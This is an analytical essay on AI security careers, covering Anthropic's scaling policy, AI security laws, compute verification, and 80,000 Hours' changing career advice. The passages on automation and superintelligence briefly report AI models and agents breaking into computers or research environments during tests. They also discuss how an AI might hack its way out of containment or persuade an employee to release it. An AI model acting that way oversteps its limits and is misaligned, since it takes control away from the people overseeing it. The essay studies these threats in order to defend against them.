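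Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) describes the company's framework, first released in September 2023, as a public commitment about models capable of causing catastrophic harm. Anthropic promised not to train or deploy them without safety and security measures that keep the risk acceptable. It works roughly like this:

1. Anthropic decides in advance which abilities would make a model too dangerous to keep under its existing security.
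2. It tests its models for those abilities as they become more capable.
3. If a model has them, or if Anthropic cannot show that it does not, the company must meet a higher security standard.
4. If it cannot meet the standard, it must pause training or deployment until it can.

Under such a rule, weak security can hold up a product. A security chief who needs ten more engineers now has to persuade colleagues only that the next model cannot go ahead without those hires, rather than that a catastrophe is likely. In the 2024 account, Anthropic said the framework had been especially valuable in helping its security team set priorities. It said preparing for the higher standard had taken "a surge of effort" and would change every aspect of employees' daily work. For example, staff would need other people's approval to access sensitive systems, and that access would be temporary.

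The six-week model delay that Anthropic announced in November 2026 suggests that the company was willing to bear some of the cost. Johnson (2026) reported in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* that Amodei might extend it "if we are not satisfied with our safety and security progress by January". If Anthropic meant this, it had a strong reason to hire security staff.

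Anthropic can rewrite the rules, which is an obvious weakness of the arrangement. Anthropic (2026) lists three new versions that took effect between late April and early July that year. Revisions may strengthen a policy as easily as weaken it, but jobs that depend on a voluntary commitment are less secure than jobs that depend on a law.

The demand also differed from the forecast. Zabel and Muehlhauser worried most about governments, but the higher standard that Anthropic was preparing for in 2024 was meant to stop thieves who were not working for a state. Anthropic said the standard would be insufficient against states or groups with substantial state backing. It considered an insider's compromised device the most likely way in. Chaver likewise saw a large gap between what AI companies would currently buy and the protection that RAND's top level requires. Most of the jobs at AI companies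 so far may therefore involve defending against criminals and careless or dishonest employees, with defence against states still to come.

Companies filled their most senior security posts from industry. Anthropic's first chief information security officer, Jason Clinton, joined in April 2023 after more than a decade at Google, where he worked on defending the Chrome browser's infrastructure against advanced attackers, according to Databricks' *Jason Clinton*. He later became deputy to Vitaly Gudanets, who came from Netflix, The Stack reported. OpenAI hired Dane Stuckey from the software company Palantir, according to heise's *From Palantir to OpenAI*. Clinton's career matches the 2019 post's advice to train on a top team at a company such as Google, but he joined Google long before the post was published.

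### Governments and laws

Governments have so far created fewer of these jobs than companies have. 80,000 Hours wrote in its 2026 career review that government roles made up only a small fraction of AI security jobs.

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, accounted for 215 of the 386 listings from public institutions in Zurek's data. The most common tags on its listings were research (117), policy (84) and software engineering (71), so information security ranked fourth at best, despite the institute's name. Some of its researchers test how well AI systems can hack, which takes security expertise even when the job is listed as research.

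Its American counterpart is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the Commerce Department. 80,000 Hours recommends it as a place to work on policies that push companies towards better security. Neither body appears to have published how many security specialists it employs. Their tests and standards may create more security work inside companies than within the two bodies themselves.

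Legislators have also begun to require security, though mostly in general terms. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires the largest AI developers to publish and follow a safety framework that covers how they protect unreleased model weights from unauthorised changes or transfer by insiders or outsiders. The law sets no minimum level of protection, so a company with modest defences can comply if it describes them accurately and maintains them. A theft of weights counts as a "critical safety incident" only if it results in death or injury.

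New York's RAISE Act largely follows California's model. From January 2027 it will require large developers to publish their frameworks and to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California. The three-day deadline will probably lead to more hiring than the duty to publish, because a company needs people on call who can quickly work out what an intruder did.

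The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is more specific. Companies that sign its safety and security chapter agree to set a security goal that states which attackers they intend to stop, and to take measures to meet it. The goal must cover insiders, outsiders who do not work for a state, and any other attackers the company expects. Like Anthropic's 2024 standard, the code does not single out states. The code is voluntary, but the EU's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful models to ensure adequate cybersecurity for the models and the buildings and machines that run them.

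These rules can't explain most of the hiring so far. Anthropic reported its 8% figure more than a year before the European code appeared, and California's law was in force for only the last ten weeks of the three years that Zurek studied. If legislation matters to the forecast, it will do so between now and 2029. Auditors and regulators will also need people who can judge whether companies describe their defences accurately, and few of those jobs exist yet.

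### From cryptographic checks to compute verification

Zabel and Muehlhauser predicted the kinds of work well. They expected most of the demand to come from protecting AI projects, and more than half of Chaver's contributors work on secrecy or tampering. They also thought that researchers with security training could study how AI would automate hacking and defence. Chaver estimated that 70 to 80 people were working on ways to measure this, which was not one of her five neglected problems. Anthropic's *Frontier Red Team* describes a team at the company that studies what AI means for cybersecurity. Zabel and Muehlhauser did not discuss defending a company's systems against its own AI agents. That task had become pressing by 2026, when Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* described incidents in which its models got into other people's computers during tests.

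Their most far-sighted suggestion was that rival AI projects might use cryptography to check what the others were doing, including how they used their computing power. They cited a 2018 paper by Martic and colleagues, who had studied how to divide a model among several parties so that none could run it alone. Researchers now use the term "compute verification" for the broader problem of checking how computing power is used.

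If two countries agree not to train any model above a certain size, each needs to know that the other's chips are doing only permitted work, but neither wants to reveal its software or its customers' data. An inspector could ask for a log of everything a data centre has run, pick some jobs at random and run them again to see whether the results match.

If 1% of the logged jobs are disguised pieces of a forbidden training run, and the inspector repeats 300 of them, the chance of missing every disguised job is:

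0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05

The inspector therefore has about a 95% chance of catching the cheat, but only if the log is complete. A determined cheat would leave the forbidden jobs out of the log, run them on chips the inspector doesn't know about, or tamper with the equipment that keeps the log. Making the log trustworthy is a security problem, and it is harder than the arithmetic.

80,000 Hours lists several techniques that address it. Chips could carry a hardware "fingerprint" and use digital signatures to prove their identity and location to a registry. Packaging could show whether someone has opened or moved them. Specialists would then try to defeat these protections before a government does. The zero-knowledge proofs that Zabel and Muehlhauser mentioned could in principle let an operator prove that a job was permitted.

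The work is unusual because the attacker owns the machine. A company's security team normally protects a computer for the people who control the building, but an inspector has to trust a device in a rival's data centre, where the rival can take it apart. That requires expertise in hardware as well as cryptography, but the 2019 post mentioned only cryptographic methods.

Chaver estimated that 20 to 30 people were working on compute verification, which by itself could come close to the forecast of 25. She also gave an example of how such work reaches the market. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, was the first to promote verifying where chips are. The Trump administration later mentioned the idea in its AI Action Plan, and Nvidia developed it as a feature. This solves only part of the problem, because an inspector who knows where a chip is still doesn't know what it is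 computing. Anthropic's Frontier Red Team has since published research on "provable inference" (inference means running a trained model).

Demand for the rest depends on politics. Export controls already give governments a reason to track chips, but checks on training would matter most under agreements that rival companies and countries mostly haven't made yet. If they reach such agreements before 2029, they will need far more than 30 people at short notice. Otherwise, verification may remain a small research field funded by philanthropists.

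### Will AI do the work instead?

In 2019, Zabel and Muehlhauser did not say how automation might affect their forecast. By 2026, AI systems were sorting almost all of OpenAI's initial security alerts before a human analyst saw them, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI tightens defenses after AI agents breach research environment*. The company was also connecting some alerts to limited automatic responses, but left high-impact decisions to people.

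AI was also creating work. Clinton wrote in *How Anthropic secures its AI-native software development lifecycle* that the company's engineers were shipping eight times as much code per quarter as they had between 2021 and 2025, and that Claude was writing about 80% of it. Security reviews had to keep pace to avoid delaying the work. No company could hire eight times as many reviewers, so AI would have to do much of the reviewing too.

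Sorting alerts is typical work for a junior analyst, whereas the forecast was about people with significant expertise. These experts' jobs look safer for now, because somebody has to decide which attackers to plan for and take responsibility for the result. But if AI systems learn to do that too, employers could need fewer security staff in 2029 than they do today, even if their security needs grow.

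## Is better security good on every view of AI risk?

Protecting AI projects deserves an altruist's effort only if it makes the world safer, whether people or AI systems do the work. People disagree about what makes advanced AI dangerous, and a job that seems vital to someone who fears terrorists may seem pointless to someone who fears uncontrollable AI. Advocates of security careers came to argue that this disagreement hardly matters in their field, because better security helps whichever danger is real. If they are right, newcomers can train for years without first deciding which view of AI risk is correct.

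### How the claim grew

Zabel and Muehlhauser made the weaker claim in 2019 that worry about theft was common among people who studied AI strategy. Most of them presumably chose the subject because they already thought AI was dangerous, so their agreement is weak evidence of what others would think.

In the October 2019 interview published by Wiblin and Harris, Wiblin treated security's other uses as a bonus, but Schneier thought the case for security work didn't depend on a catastrophe involving AI or biology. He advised people to join the field because they were worried about the iPhone rather than the Terminator. He described security as infrastructure that does nothing by itself but lets everything else work, and said people want door locks only because they don't want burglars. He argued that internet-connected cars with human drivers already carry most of the risks of driverless ones,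 and that people were already stealing AI models and tricking them with doctored inputs. He expected work on these problems to stay useful, saying "my solutions today will carry forward."

Schneier's version is the easiest to accept, but it supports the 2019 conclusion least. When Wiblin asked about finding the organisations that most needed protection, Schneier said there was no need to optimise, and that he cared less what people did as long as they did something. On his reasoning, working for a hospital or a human rights group is as good as working for an AI company.

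Karnofsky made the boldest claim, in his 2023 interview, which 80,000 Hours later excerpted. He said he had thought about many ways the future could go well, and found "almost no story" in which someone evil steals the weights. He said security would help with many worries, including misaligned AI, AI-designed weapons, flaws in how an AI makes decisions, and "mind crime", the mistreatment of digital minds. If governments licensed AI developers, he would make security a condition of the licence.

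Wiblin then applied the idea to politics in an interview with Tantum Collins, who had worked on AI policy at the White House. Wiblin said that better security should appeal to national security officials, who want to keep dangerous technology from terrorists and rival states, and to people who fear extinction. He guessed that most others would find it good "or at worst neutral", so a broad coalition might support requiring extremely high security for the most advanced models. Collins said he thought that was "totally right", though neither named a group that had joined such a coalition.

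These statements run together three different kinds of robustness:

- Security might help against many dangers, such as misuse, loss of control and reckless races.
- People in many political camps might support it, whatever they fear or hope for.
- It might be worth having under many forecasts, whether AI advances quickly, slowly or hardly at all.

A policy can address several AI risks without having broad political support. For example, a worldwide ban on training larger models might reduce several dangers at once, but it would bitterly divide political camps.

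### What experts say when asked

Rethink Priorities' *Survey on intermediate goals in AI governance* is the survey best designed to test the claim. In October and November 2022, Räuker and Aird wrote to 229 people they considered knowledgeable about the field, and 107 (47%) replied. Each respondent described a "theory of victory", their main plan for getting through the development of transformative AI with a good outcome, and said how they would feel about funders supporting each of 53 goals. Comparing the two sets of answers could show which goals appeal to people with very different plans. But Rethink Priorities shares the results only on request and expects readers to follow its rules on passing them on, so the level of support for security is not public. One of the team later pointed out that the survey predates ChatGPT and much of the policy debate that followed.

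*Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance* (Schuett et al., 2023) contains the published figures from a second survey. The researchers asked 92 experts how far they agreed with 50 statements about what leading AI developers should do, and 51 (55%) replied between late April and early May 2023. Some statements were optional, so fewer people answered those.

| Practice | Agreed | Disagreed | Respondents |
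|---|---|---|---|
| Having a plan for responding to security incidents | 97.4% | 2.6% | 39 |
| Protecting against espionage | 97.4% | 2.6% | 38 |
| Sharing security information across the industry | 92.1% | 0% | 38 |
| "Military-grade" information security | 88.2% | 5.9% | 51 |
| Average of all 50 practices | 85.2% | 4.6% | – |
| Not open-sourcing unsafe models | 84.3% | 13.7% | 51 |
| Requiring two people to approve critical decisions | 84.2% | 2.6% | 38 |
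| Following security standards | 78.4% | 5.9% | 51 |

Schuett and colleagues used "military-grade" to mean security that keeps pace with a model's abilities and eventually matches or exceeds that of intelligence agencies. Of the 51 experts, 45 agreed with this demanding standard, but they agreed with nearly every practice in the survey. Military-grade security scored 1.40 on a scale from −2 to 2, about the same as the average of 1.39, and ranked 25th out of 50 practices. Outside audits of models had more support, with 98% agreement. So the survey does not support the idea that security is less controversial than other practices.

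Staff at AI developers supported military-grade security less strongly (1.28) than people at think tanks and non-profits did (1.73), although they supported the 50 practices more strongly overall. The difference on military-grade security was not statistically significant. If it is real, one reason may be that developers' staff would have to work under the restrictions.

Schuett and colleagues did not ask respondents for their reasons, and they suspected that the abstract wording of the statements had raised agreement. They chose experts in AGI safety and governance, and 25 of the 51 respondents worked at AI developers. Their results are reasonable evidence that specialists with varied worries accept security measures, but not that rival political camps do.

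*Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (2024) reported the views of a wider range of experts, 76 in all, on 27 measures. Their fields included critical infrastructure, democratic processes and discrimination as well as AI safety. One of the three measures that stood out combined reporting safety incidents with sharing security information. This is the best survey evidence that security measures appeal to more than just people who fear extinction. But the measure involves telling others about weaknesses and failures, which is quite different from restricting access to a model.

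### The claim, view by view

The judgements in this table are rough. They concern stronger protection for the most advanced models.

| What someone fears or hopes for | Likely effect of stronger security | What could change it |
|---|---|---|
| Terrorists or criminals misuse AI | Helps | Similar models become free to download |
| A hostile state misuses AI | Helps if the defences delay or stop states | The state builds or distils its own model |
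| Nobody can control a powerful AI | Helps somewhat, by limiting reckless copies and unauthorised actions | The AI outwits every defence |
| Developers race and skip checks | Usually helps | Rivals who can't see each other's progress assume the worst |
| A few people use AI to seize power | Mixed | Depends on who holds the model and who can check on them |
| States go to war over AI | Mixed, and perhaps harmful | States find other ways to reassure or deter each other |
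| AI's main harms are today's | Helps little, though security work elsewhere helps a lot | Attackers use stolen models for ordinary crime |
| Free access to AI makes the world safer | Harms, if it keeps models from the public | The protection only stops tampering |

A stolen model is especially open to misuse because its developer can no longer supervise it. A thief can remove the safeguards and also avoids the developer's monitoring of customers' requests, as Sella Nevo, who led RAND's work on protecting model weights, pointed out in remarks excerpted by 80,000 Hours.

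The benefit is less direct for someone who fears misalignment, because security doesn't change a model's aims, and a careful developer can lose control of a model that no one has stolen. Security still helps by keeping the model away from less careful people and by restricting what the model itself can reach. Chaver thought a lot of the work in her field would be useful against rogue AI, hostile states and terrorists. For example, an access control that requires a second person's approval to copy the weights can stop a spy, a bribed employee or an AI agent.

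### When spying makes people calmer

The commenter who doubted in 2022 that AI labs could keep out the best-resourced states also pointed out that espionage sometimes reduces risk. A developer may take more care if it learns from spying that its competitors are far behind. Spies can also find out whether a country is breaking a treaty.

The developer from the earlier examples plans six months of checks and wants to release first. Suppose it does not know whether its closest rival is two months behind or ten, and thinks the two equally likely. If its leaders assume the worst, they allow two months for checks. A spy who discovers the truth lets them complete all six months whenever the rival is ten months behind, so the average becomes:

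0.5 × 2 months + 0.5 × 6 months = 4 months

Spying has doubled the expected testing. But if the leaders would otherwise have assumed that the rival was ten months behind, they would have completed all six months of testing without the spy's report, and the report cuts the average to four. Better intelligence reassures leaders who fear the worst but alarms complacent ones. In a race, leaders who fear the worst are probably more common.

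To provide this kind of reassurance, a spy only needs to learn how far a rival has got, not copy its model. A security team can protect the weights more strictly than the project's timetable, and leaders can tell rivals some things openly. Compute verification might one day provide similar reassurance without spying. Until then, defences that keep out thieves will also keep out spies whose reports might have reassured someone. The commenter still expected better security to do more good than harm, which seems right as long as a copied model is much more dangerous than a leaked timetable.

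### Protecting the wrong people

Karnofsky valued security partly because delaying a thief by a few months could make a big difference. But that delay could also give the model's owner too much power. In his February 2023 Cold Takes post, he wrote that advanced AI might achieve the equivalent of hundreds of years of scientific progress in a few months. A country or coalition that got there slightly earlier could become far more powerful than all others. Good security would protect that lead, whatever the owner planned to do with it.

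Karnofsky also worried about powerful AI spreading too widely before anyone had assessed the risks, for instance if it let people with basic biology training kill millions. But he warned that people tend to be overconfident about which countries and companies are the "good guys". His claim about robustness in the later interview depends on judging who they are, because he wanted "the people with good values" to control more of the powerful systems. Someone who trusts a leading developer no more than the likely thief has much less reason to protect the developer's lead.

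Many AI safety specialists now take this danger seriously. The *Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk, AGI timelines* reported answers from 59 people who attended a summit on existential risk in February 2026. Of these, 43 (73%) wanted their community to put more resources into preventing humans from using AI to take over and, for instance, create a permanent authoritarian state. No other kind of risk attracted such strong agreement. A commenter objected that the organisers had picked like-minded people and had suggested they read arguments for this priority. An organiser replied that the reading probably had less influence than the commenter thought. Either way, the people most likely to take up the 2019 case now worry a good deal about a risk that strict secrecy could make worse.

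Secrecy can also hide misconduct. If only 20 people may look inside a company's strongest model, only those 20 can report that it is dangerous or that the company is misusing it. Tom Davidson, another guest whose remarks 80,000 Hours excerpted, worried about "secret loyalties", where someone builds an AI that covertly serves a particular person or group. Strict access rules make it harder for a junior employee to plant such a loyalty, but they do less to stop a chief executive and leave fewer people able to notice.

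The usual reply is that good security also restrains insiders. Two-person approval rules apply to senior staff too, and an auditor can use tamper-proof logs to see who changed a model and when. The experts surveyed by Schuett and colleagues evidently saw no conflict between espionage protection and outside audits, since large majorities supported both. But a company chooses whether to let auditors in, and a security officer usually reports to the people an auditor might need to investigate. Security is much more clearly beneficial where outsiders have a right to inspect the project.

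If a specialist publishes a better security method, such as a new way to protect model weights, a reckless company or a dictatorship can use it too. Someone who works inside a single organisation has more control over who benefits, provided they choose that organisation well.

### Would a well-guarded project invite an attack?

The most developed argument against protecting AI from states came in March 2025 from Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, and Alexandr Wang of the data company Scale AI. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, considered what countries would do as a rival approached superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than humans at nearly all intellectual tasks. Hendrycks (2025), in *On the Rationality of Deterring ASI*, summarised the reasoning:

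1. If one country builds a superintelligence and controls it, that country threatens the survival of the others. If it loses control, it endangers everyone.
2. Other countries therefore have reason to sabotage the project before it succeeds, by secretly spoiling training runs or by physically attacking data centres.
3. Each country knows this, so none dares to make an open bid for dominance.

They called this situation Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. Hendrycks and Khoja later defended the idea against critics in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (2025). Delaney writes in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* that attacks might extend to the energy supplies that training depends on.

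If deterrence works like this, very strong security could be dangerous. A country can't deter a rival's project if it has no way to disrupt it. And if it can't see into the project, it has to guess how close the rival is, so it may attack too early. Theft may even make an attack less likely, since a government that can copy the leading model has less need to bomb the building that holds it.

Hendrycks and his co-authors still wanted governments to prioritise keeping the weights of advanced models from "rogue actors", because countries can deter each other but can't reliably deter terrorists. In his summary, Hendrycks recommended aiming for the third or fourth of RAND's five security levels, which he described as protection against insiders and attackers who do not work for a state. He granted that the top level had benefits, but called reaching it a "remarkably daunting task" and arguably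 much less crucial. He also opposed a secret American "Manhattan Project" for superintelligence, arguing that rivals would easily find its data centres, that many researchers had family in rival countries or would fail security clearance, and that the cost of hardening everything would slow the project down.

His readers found weaknesses in the theory. One noted that a country can't count on sabotage working if its rival's cybersecurity is too good. Another expected any state that understood the plan to put its computers deep underground and disconnect them from the internet. A third doubted that cyberattacks could disable anything for more than days or weeks, given the dozens of large data centre campuses that already existed. If the third reader is right, better cybersecurity takes away little deterrence, because the threat of cyberattack never provided much. Any real deterrent would have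 to come from physical attacks, which a company's security engineers can't do much to prevent.

Distinguishing theft from sabotage answers part of the objection. Two countries could in principle guard their weights closely while leaving their data centres open to inspection and vulnerable to attack. But the same defences often prevent both theft and sabotage, because an intruder who can copy files can often corrupt them. So the objection is weak against efforts to stop criminals and dishonest employees, but it is a serious reason to doubt efforts to shut out a superpower. No one has tested the theory, and it would take a crisis to do so.

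This matters particularly for the 2019 case because Zabel and Muehlhauser hoped that motivated people would concentrate on resisting states, and the overall effect of that kind of security is the hardest to predict.

### People who want the weights released

Schneier told Wiblin that most computer security has no opponents, because nobody wants the power to fail or mobile phones to stop working. He said elections are different, because half the country benefits if a disputed result stands and the other half benefits if it is overturned. Securing AI weights has become more like securing elections, because many people want the weights to be public.

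Hendrycks and colleagues, who reject this position, described it as part of a "hands-off" strategy. They say its supporters want developers to keep releasing advanced models openly and believe that AI helps defenders more than attackers. Some supporters also fear that restrictions will concentrate power. People who hold these views would see harm in a law that requires developers to keep their weights secret, so Wiblin was wrong to think that almost everyone would see such a law as neutral at worst.

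Even among the safety experts in the 2023 survey, seven out of 51 disagreed that developers should refrain from open-sourcing unsafe models, compared with one out of 38 who disagreed with protection against espionage. The experts may have seen a difference between a developer choosing to release a model and someone stealing it.

That difference is the best reply to advocates of openness. A developer that intends to publish its weights may still want to test them first, and theft takes away that chance. Its users also need to know that the file they download is the one it published, because an attacker could plant a hidden flaw. Chaver counted protection from tampering among her neglected problems, and advocates of open weights have as much reason as others to want it. The widest political coalition is therefore likely to form around preventing tampering and theft before release, rather than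 permanent secrecy. It would lose many members if it adopted Karnofsky's suggestion that governments might arguably treat every AI model as top-secret information.

### False comfort

If states will break in anyway, security might do harm by making people feel safe. Wiblin raised this concern with Karnofsky and suggested that perhaps developers should not train models they can't protect.

Suppose a company will train a dangerous model only if it believes the chance of theft is below 20%. Its engineers reduce the true chance from 60% to 40%, but its leaders overestimate the improvement and believe the chance is 10%. The company then trains a model it would otherwise not have trained, so the risk of theft rises from zero to 40% even though security improved.

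Karnofsky thought security experts at AI companies were more likely to raise concern about AI than to ease it. If many excellent ones worked there and all said that a model was not safe, he expected everyone to feel less secure than they did amid the confusion of 2023. He also rejected "just don't train" as a plan, because it would work only if everyone in the world agreed to it forever.

His first reply works when the experts are free to give bad news and the leaders listen. His second is weaker, because a pause can be useful without lasting forever, and a company can delay one model while it improves its defences. Nova DasSarma, who worked on security at Anthropic, combined the two approaches in an interview excerpted by 80,000 Hours. DasSarma agreed that the difficulty of securing models was a reason not to train some of them, but expected people to build them anyway because powerful models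 are so appealing. DasSarma therefore wanted tools to detect and disrupt attacks in progress, and thought developers who assume a model will be stolen will think more carefully about which abilities to give it.

A company that holds back alone may fall behind. Wiblin asked Nick Joseph, who led model training at Anthropic, what would happen if the company's policy stopped it from training while less careful rivals carried on. Joseph replied that a company can never get the risk to zero, and that by adopting the policy Anthropic had tied its commercial success to its safety measures. He hoped that by then the danger would be obvious enough to make the case for a pause much clearer. Wiblin concluded that no single company could solve the problem, and that governments would have to help pay for better computer security. On that view, security work and efforts to slow AI development support each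 other, although the "just don't train" argument treats them as alternatives.

### Against a superintelligence

Chaver listed as reasonable the broader objection that a truly superintelligent AI would get past any defence, and that people should therefore work only on making AI share human aims. Such a system might hack its way out or persuade an employee to release it.

Security could still be useful before AI reaches the most advanced levels, where the objection is plausible. In his Cold Takes post, Karnofsky argued that AI systems no more capable than a skilled human could defeat humanity if enough copies were running. Ordinary controls on who can copy a model and which computers it can use are directly relevant to that danger. He also hoped that developers could keep early systems safe long enough to use them for alignment research, even if the methods would not work indefinitely. Containing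 those systems for two years might be enough if the research succeeds in that time.

Chaver similarly thought her five problems mattered most if AI reached dangerous abilities before researchers had solved alignment. Someone who expects alignment to be easy will therefore see less need for controls on AI systems, though they may still worry about theft. Someone who expects superintelligence to arrive within days of human-level AI will also see little use for these controls, because they would have too little time to work. The controls are most valuable if alignment is not easy and superintelligence takes longer to arrive.

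### Early, late or not at all

Forecasts of AI progress vary widely, even among people who work on AI risk. In the February 2026 survey, the 59 respondents gave dates from 2027 to 2045 for a 50% chance of AGI, with a median of 2033. Those who expected AGI by 2032 leaned towards putting more resources into preventing takeover by misaligned AI, while those who expected it later leaned clearly towards putting in fewer.

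The value of security work depends less on forecasts than that of some other work. Chaver pointed out that interpretability, the study of what goes on inside a model, depends more than security does on how AI systems are built. A method for interpreting today's language models may be useless if a different design replaces them, but any design has to run on computers that somebody controls.

The date AGI arrives still affects which security work is worth doing. If it arrives in 2028, companies need people who already know how to protect data centres, and a student starting in 2026 will probably be too late. If it arrives in 2045, the student has plenty of time, but the models that companies guard in 2026 will be long obsolete. If AI progress stalls, protecting an AI company mainly benefits its shareholders, and the skill does more good in the hospitals, power plants and human rights groups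 that Schneier had in mind. Only someone who can move between these jobs has useful work to do under every forecast.

### How much of the claim holds up

Karnofsky's claim comes close to being true for dangers, but "robust" can mean two things here. An action might help on every view, or it might help on balance once someone weighs all the views they find plausible. Suppose, with invented numbers, that someone gives 60% of their belief to a view on which stronger security is worth 10 points, 20% to one on which it is worth 2, and 20% to one on which it does 15 points of harm by entrenching a dictator or provoking an attack:

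0.6 × 10 + 0.2 × 2 + 0.2 × (−15) = 3.4 points

Security is worth having, though it does harm on one of the three views. If the same person gave 50% to the harmful view, 40% to the first and 10% to the second, the total would be −3.3. Most people who worry about catastrophic risk are probably closer to the first case, at least for security that stops criminals, terrorists and dishonest insiders. Even Hendrycks, who argues for deterrence by sabotage, wants that level of security. The value of security that could shut out a superpower depends on whether the project's owner is trustworthy, whether outsiders can inspect the project, and how rivals would react.

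Security skills are useful under a wider range of AI forecasts than guarding any particular model is. The claim about political support needs the most qualification. Preventing theft and tampering has wide support, but Wiblin and Collins were discussing a legal requirement for extremely high security. People who want anyone to be able to download powerful models freely have good reason to oppose such a requirement.

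## How did the argument become career advice, and who followed it?

If security helps against most of the dangers people fear from AI, an adviser can recommend it to readers who disagree about which danger is worst. Even so, 80,000 Hours waited almost four years after the 2019 post before ranking security among its top careers. By 2026 it had changed its mind about who should do the work, and mainly wanted people who already had security jobs.

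### From a podcast to a priority path

The argument reached a wider audience in October 2019 with the Schneier interview, for which Wiblin and Harris listed the post as the "motivating article". Schneier doubted much of the argument but was glad to recruit people into the field. Wiblin asked him whether there was a best way for a 25-year-old computer science graduate to get started. Schneier objected to the word "best", told listeners to look for work that made them excited to get up in the morning, and suggested that they wander through the field. He said employers were so short of staff that they hired people with general skills and trained them on the job. This was encouraging for beginners, but wandering is an unreliable way to reach the few jobs that Zabel and Muehlhauser had in mind.

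In 2020, 80,000 Hours' *Ideas for high-impact careers beyond our priority paths* listed information security as one of 14 options. The staff had asked six advisers which careers people undervalued, and leaned towards including any that came up twice. The staff thought security might be as promising for many people as the priority paths, but did not make it one because they had not spent much time investigating how people in the field could succeed and do good. The entry took its case from the 2019 post and noted Schneier's doubts. By then more people had read the argument, but there was very little new evidence for it.

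*Information security considerations for AI and the long term future*, by Ladish and Heim, followed up the post in May 2022. Around the same time, 80,000 Hours interviewed Nova DasSarma, the lead systems architect at Anthropic, who was responsible for security and for getting as much useful computation as possible out of the company's machines. She told Wiblin that Anthropic was looking for infrastructure, security and data engineers, and that it could "easily absorb another four or five people" doing work like hers. This one young company's unmet demand already exceeded the low end of the 3 to 15 people that Zabel and Muehlhauser had guessed for the whole field, although much of DasSarma's work was infrastructure rather than security.

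A career review by Jarrah Bloomfield, with contributions from Ladish, appeared on the Effective Altruism Forum in January 2023. It supplied much of the practical detail that the 2020 list had lacked. In April, 80,000 Hours made security a priority path, mostly for the reasons given in 2019. It added that key organisations, particularly AI companies, often said these jobs were very important and hard to fill, and that many wanted to hire people who cared about reducing the risk of catastrophe. It also cited a US Bureau of Labor Statistics projection that the number of information security analysts would grow by 35% between 2021 and 2031.

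Employers' statements are better evidence than Open Philanthropy's failed search because they came from several organisations, though 80,000 Hours didn't say how many or which. The official forecast is weaker support than it looks because it amounts to about 3% growth a year for the whole profession, most of which has nothing to do with catastrophic risk.

80,000 Hours continued to promote the path. Its March 2025 compilation, *15 expert takes on infosec in the age of AI*, drew on interviews it had already published, including those with DasSarma and Schneier. The compilation brought the argument to new listeners but did not add fifteen new pieces of support.

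### From beginners to professionals

The recommended routes changed more than the reasons did.

| Date | Source | Main audience | Suggested route |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2019 | Zabel and Muehlhauser | People focused on catastrophic risk who had a technical background | Train on a top security team at a company such as Google, or maybe at the NSA or GCHQ |
| 2020 | 80,000 Hours | Students and engineers | Study computer science and statistics, enter hacking competitions, or move into security within a large technology company |
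| January 2023 | Bloomfield | Students and IT workers | Take a degree or an IT support job, then a defensive security role somewhere with good practices |
| 2026 | 80,000 Hours | Experienced security professionals | Apply for AI security jobs straight away and learn about AI on the way |

The early advice assumed several years of preparation. In the comments under the 2019 post, one of its authors said the best training would expose someone to many kinds of challenge, very capable and well-funded attackers, and problems that need new solutions. A commenter added practice in attacking systems and in persuading non-technical colleagues to adopt security measures. The same commenter warned against most start-ups, saying they do not value security, and recommended specialist security firms such as Trail of Bits.

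Bloomfield's review was the most welcoming to beginners. Bloomfield told them to test their interest with free hacking exercises or by building and securing a web server at home, and said that many successful practitioners had no degree. But Bloomfield also advised them to spend their first few years wherever they would learn fastest. This often ruled out the small organisations that the 2019 post was mainly meant to help, because they seldom had anyone who could teach a newcomer.

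80,000 Hours had retitled the review "AI security" by 2026 and was writing for a different reader. It wrote that the work was "a much better fit" for people with security experience. It reasoned that someone can learn most of the relevant AI independently, because it is largely conceptual, whereas security takes years of practice, including practice at thinking like an attacker. Organisations working on AI couldn't wait for their own specialists to learn to think that way.

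Two training schemes suggest that security takes longer to learn than AI. Before he joined Anthropic, Jason Clinton used an 18-month programme at Google to turn strong software engineers into security staff, and reported that it had worked. The Heron AI Security Fellowship places experienced security professionals, who need no experience with AI, in small AI research teams for four months, at 8 to 30 hours a week. The comparison is rough, since the fellows learn enough to contribute to one project, not to become AI experts. But Clinton's recruits were already good engineers, and a beginner would need much longer than 18 months.

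The time left before AGI also matters. A student who starts a four-year degree in late 2026 and then spends three years on a security team will be ready in late 2033. In a February 2026 survey of people at a summit on existential risk, the median date for a 50% chance of AGI was 2033. Someone who started the same route in 2019 would have finished in 2026, just as 80,000 Hours was asking for experienced people. The 2019 and 2026 advice are therefore less opposed than they seem. In 2026, 80,000 Hours was looking for the kind of person its earlier advice might have produced, but it no longer expected there to be time to train many more.

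In 2019, an experienced security engineer persuaded by the argument might have found only a few suitable openings worldwide. The 2026 review names 18 organisations where such a person could work, from the largest AI companies to small research groups. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety*, which drew on about three years of hiring documents, confirmed that technical safety research was short of senior people rather than juniors, but said only that security "might" need more people.

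The reviews' opening examples show how much the subject had changed. Bloomfield's review began with the 2016 theft of emails from John Podesta, the chair of Hillary Clinton's presidential campaign. An aide had called the hackers' message "legitimate", and later said he had meant to type "illegitimate". Bloomfield's lesson was that important organisations of all kinds need competent security staff. The 2026 review begins with Anthropic's decision that April to delay releasing its model Mythos, which had found flaws in every major operating system and web browser. Schneier had told Wiblin in 2019 that machines would eventually find such flaws, and that there would be a bad period before defenders fixed them. That period had now begun, which gave 80,000 Hours another reason to prefer people who could start at once.

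The new focus omitted some of the 2019 case. Bloomfield had still listed researchers with harmful genetic sequences among the people who needed protection. The 2026 review is about AI and mentions engineered viruses mainly as something terrorists might design with a model whose safeguards they had bypassed, so it offers little help to readers who want to protect biological research. The review also treats motive as less important than Zabel and Muehlhauser did. A focus on catastrophic risk appears in its short list of "other things that help", alongside the ability to work in the United States and obtain a security clearance.

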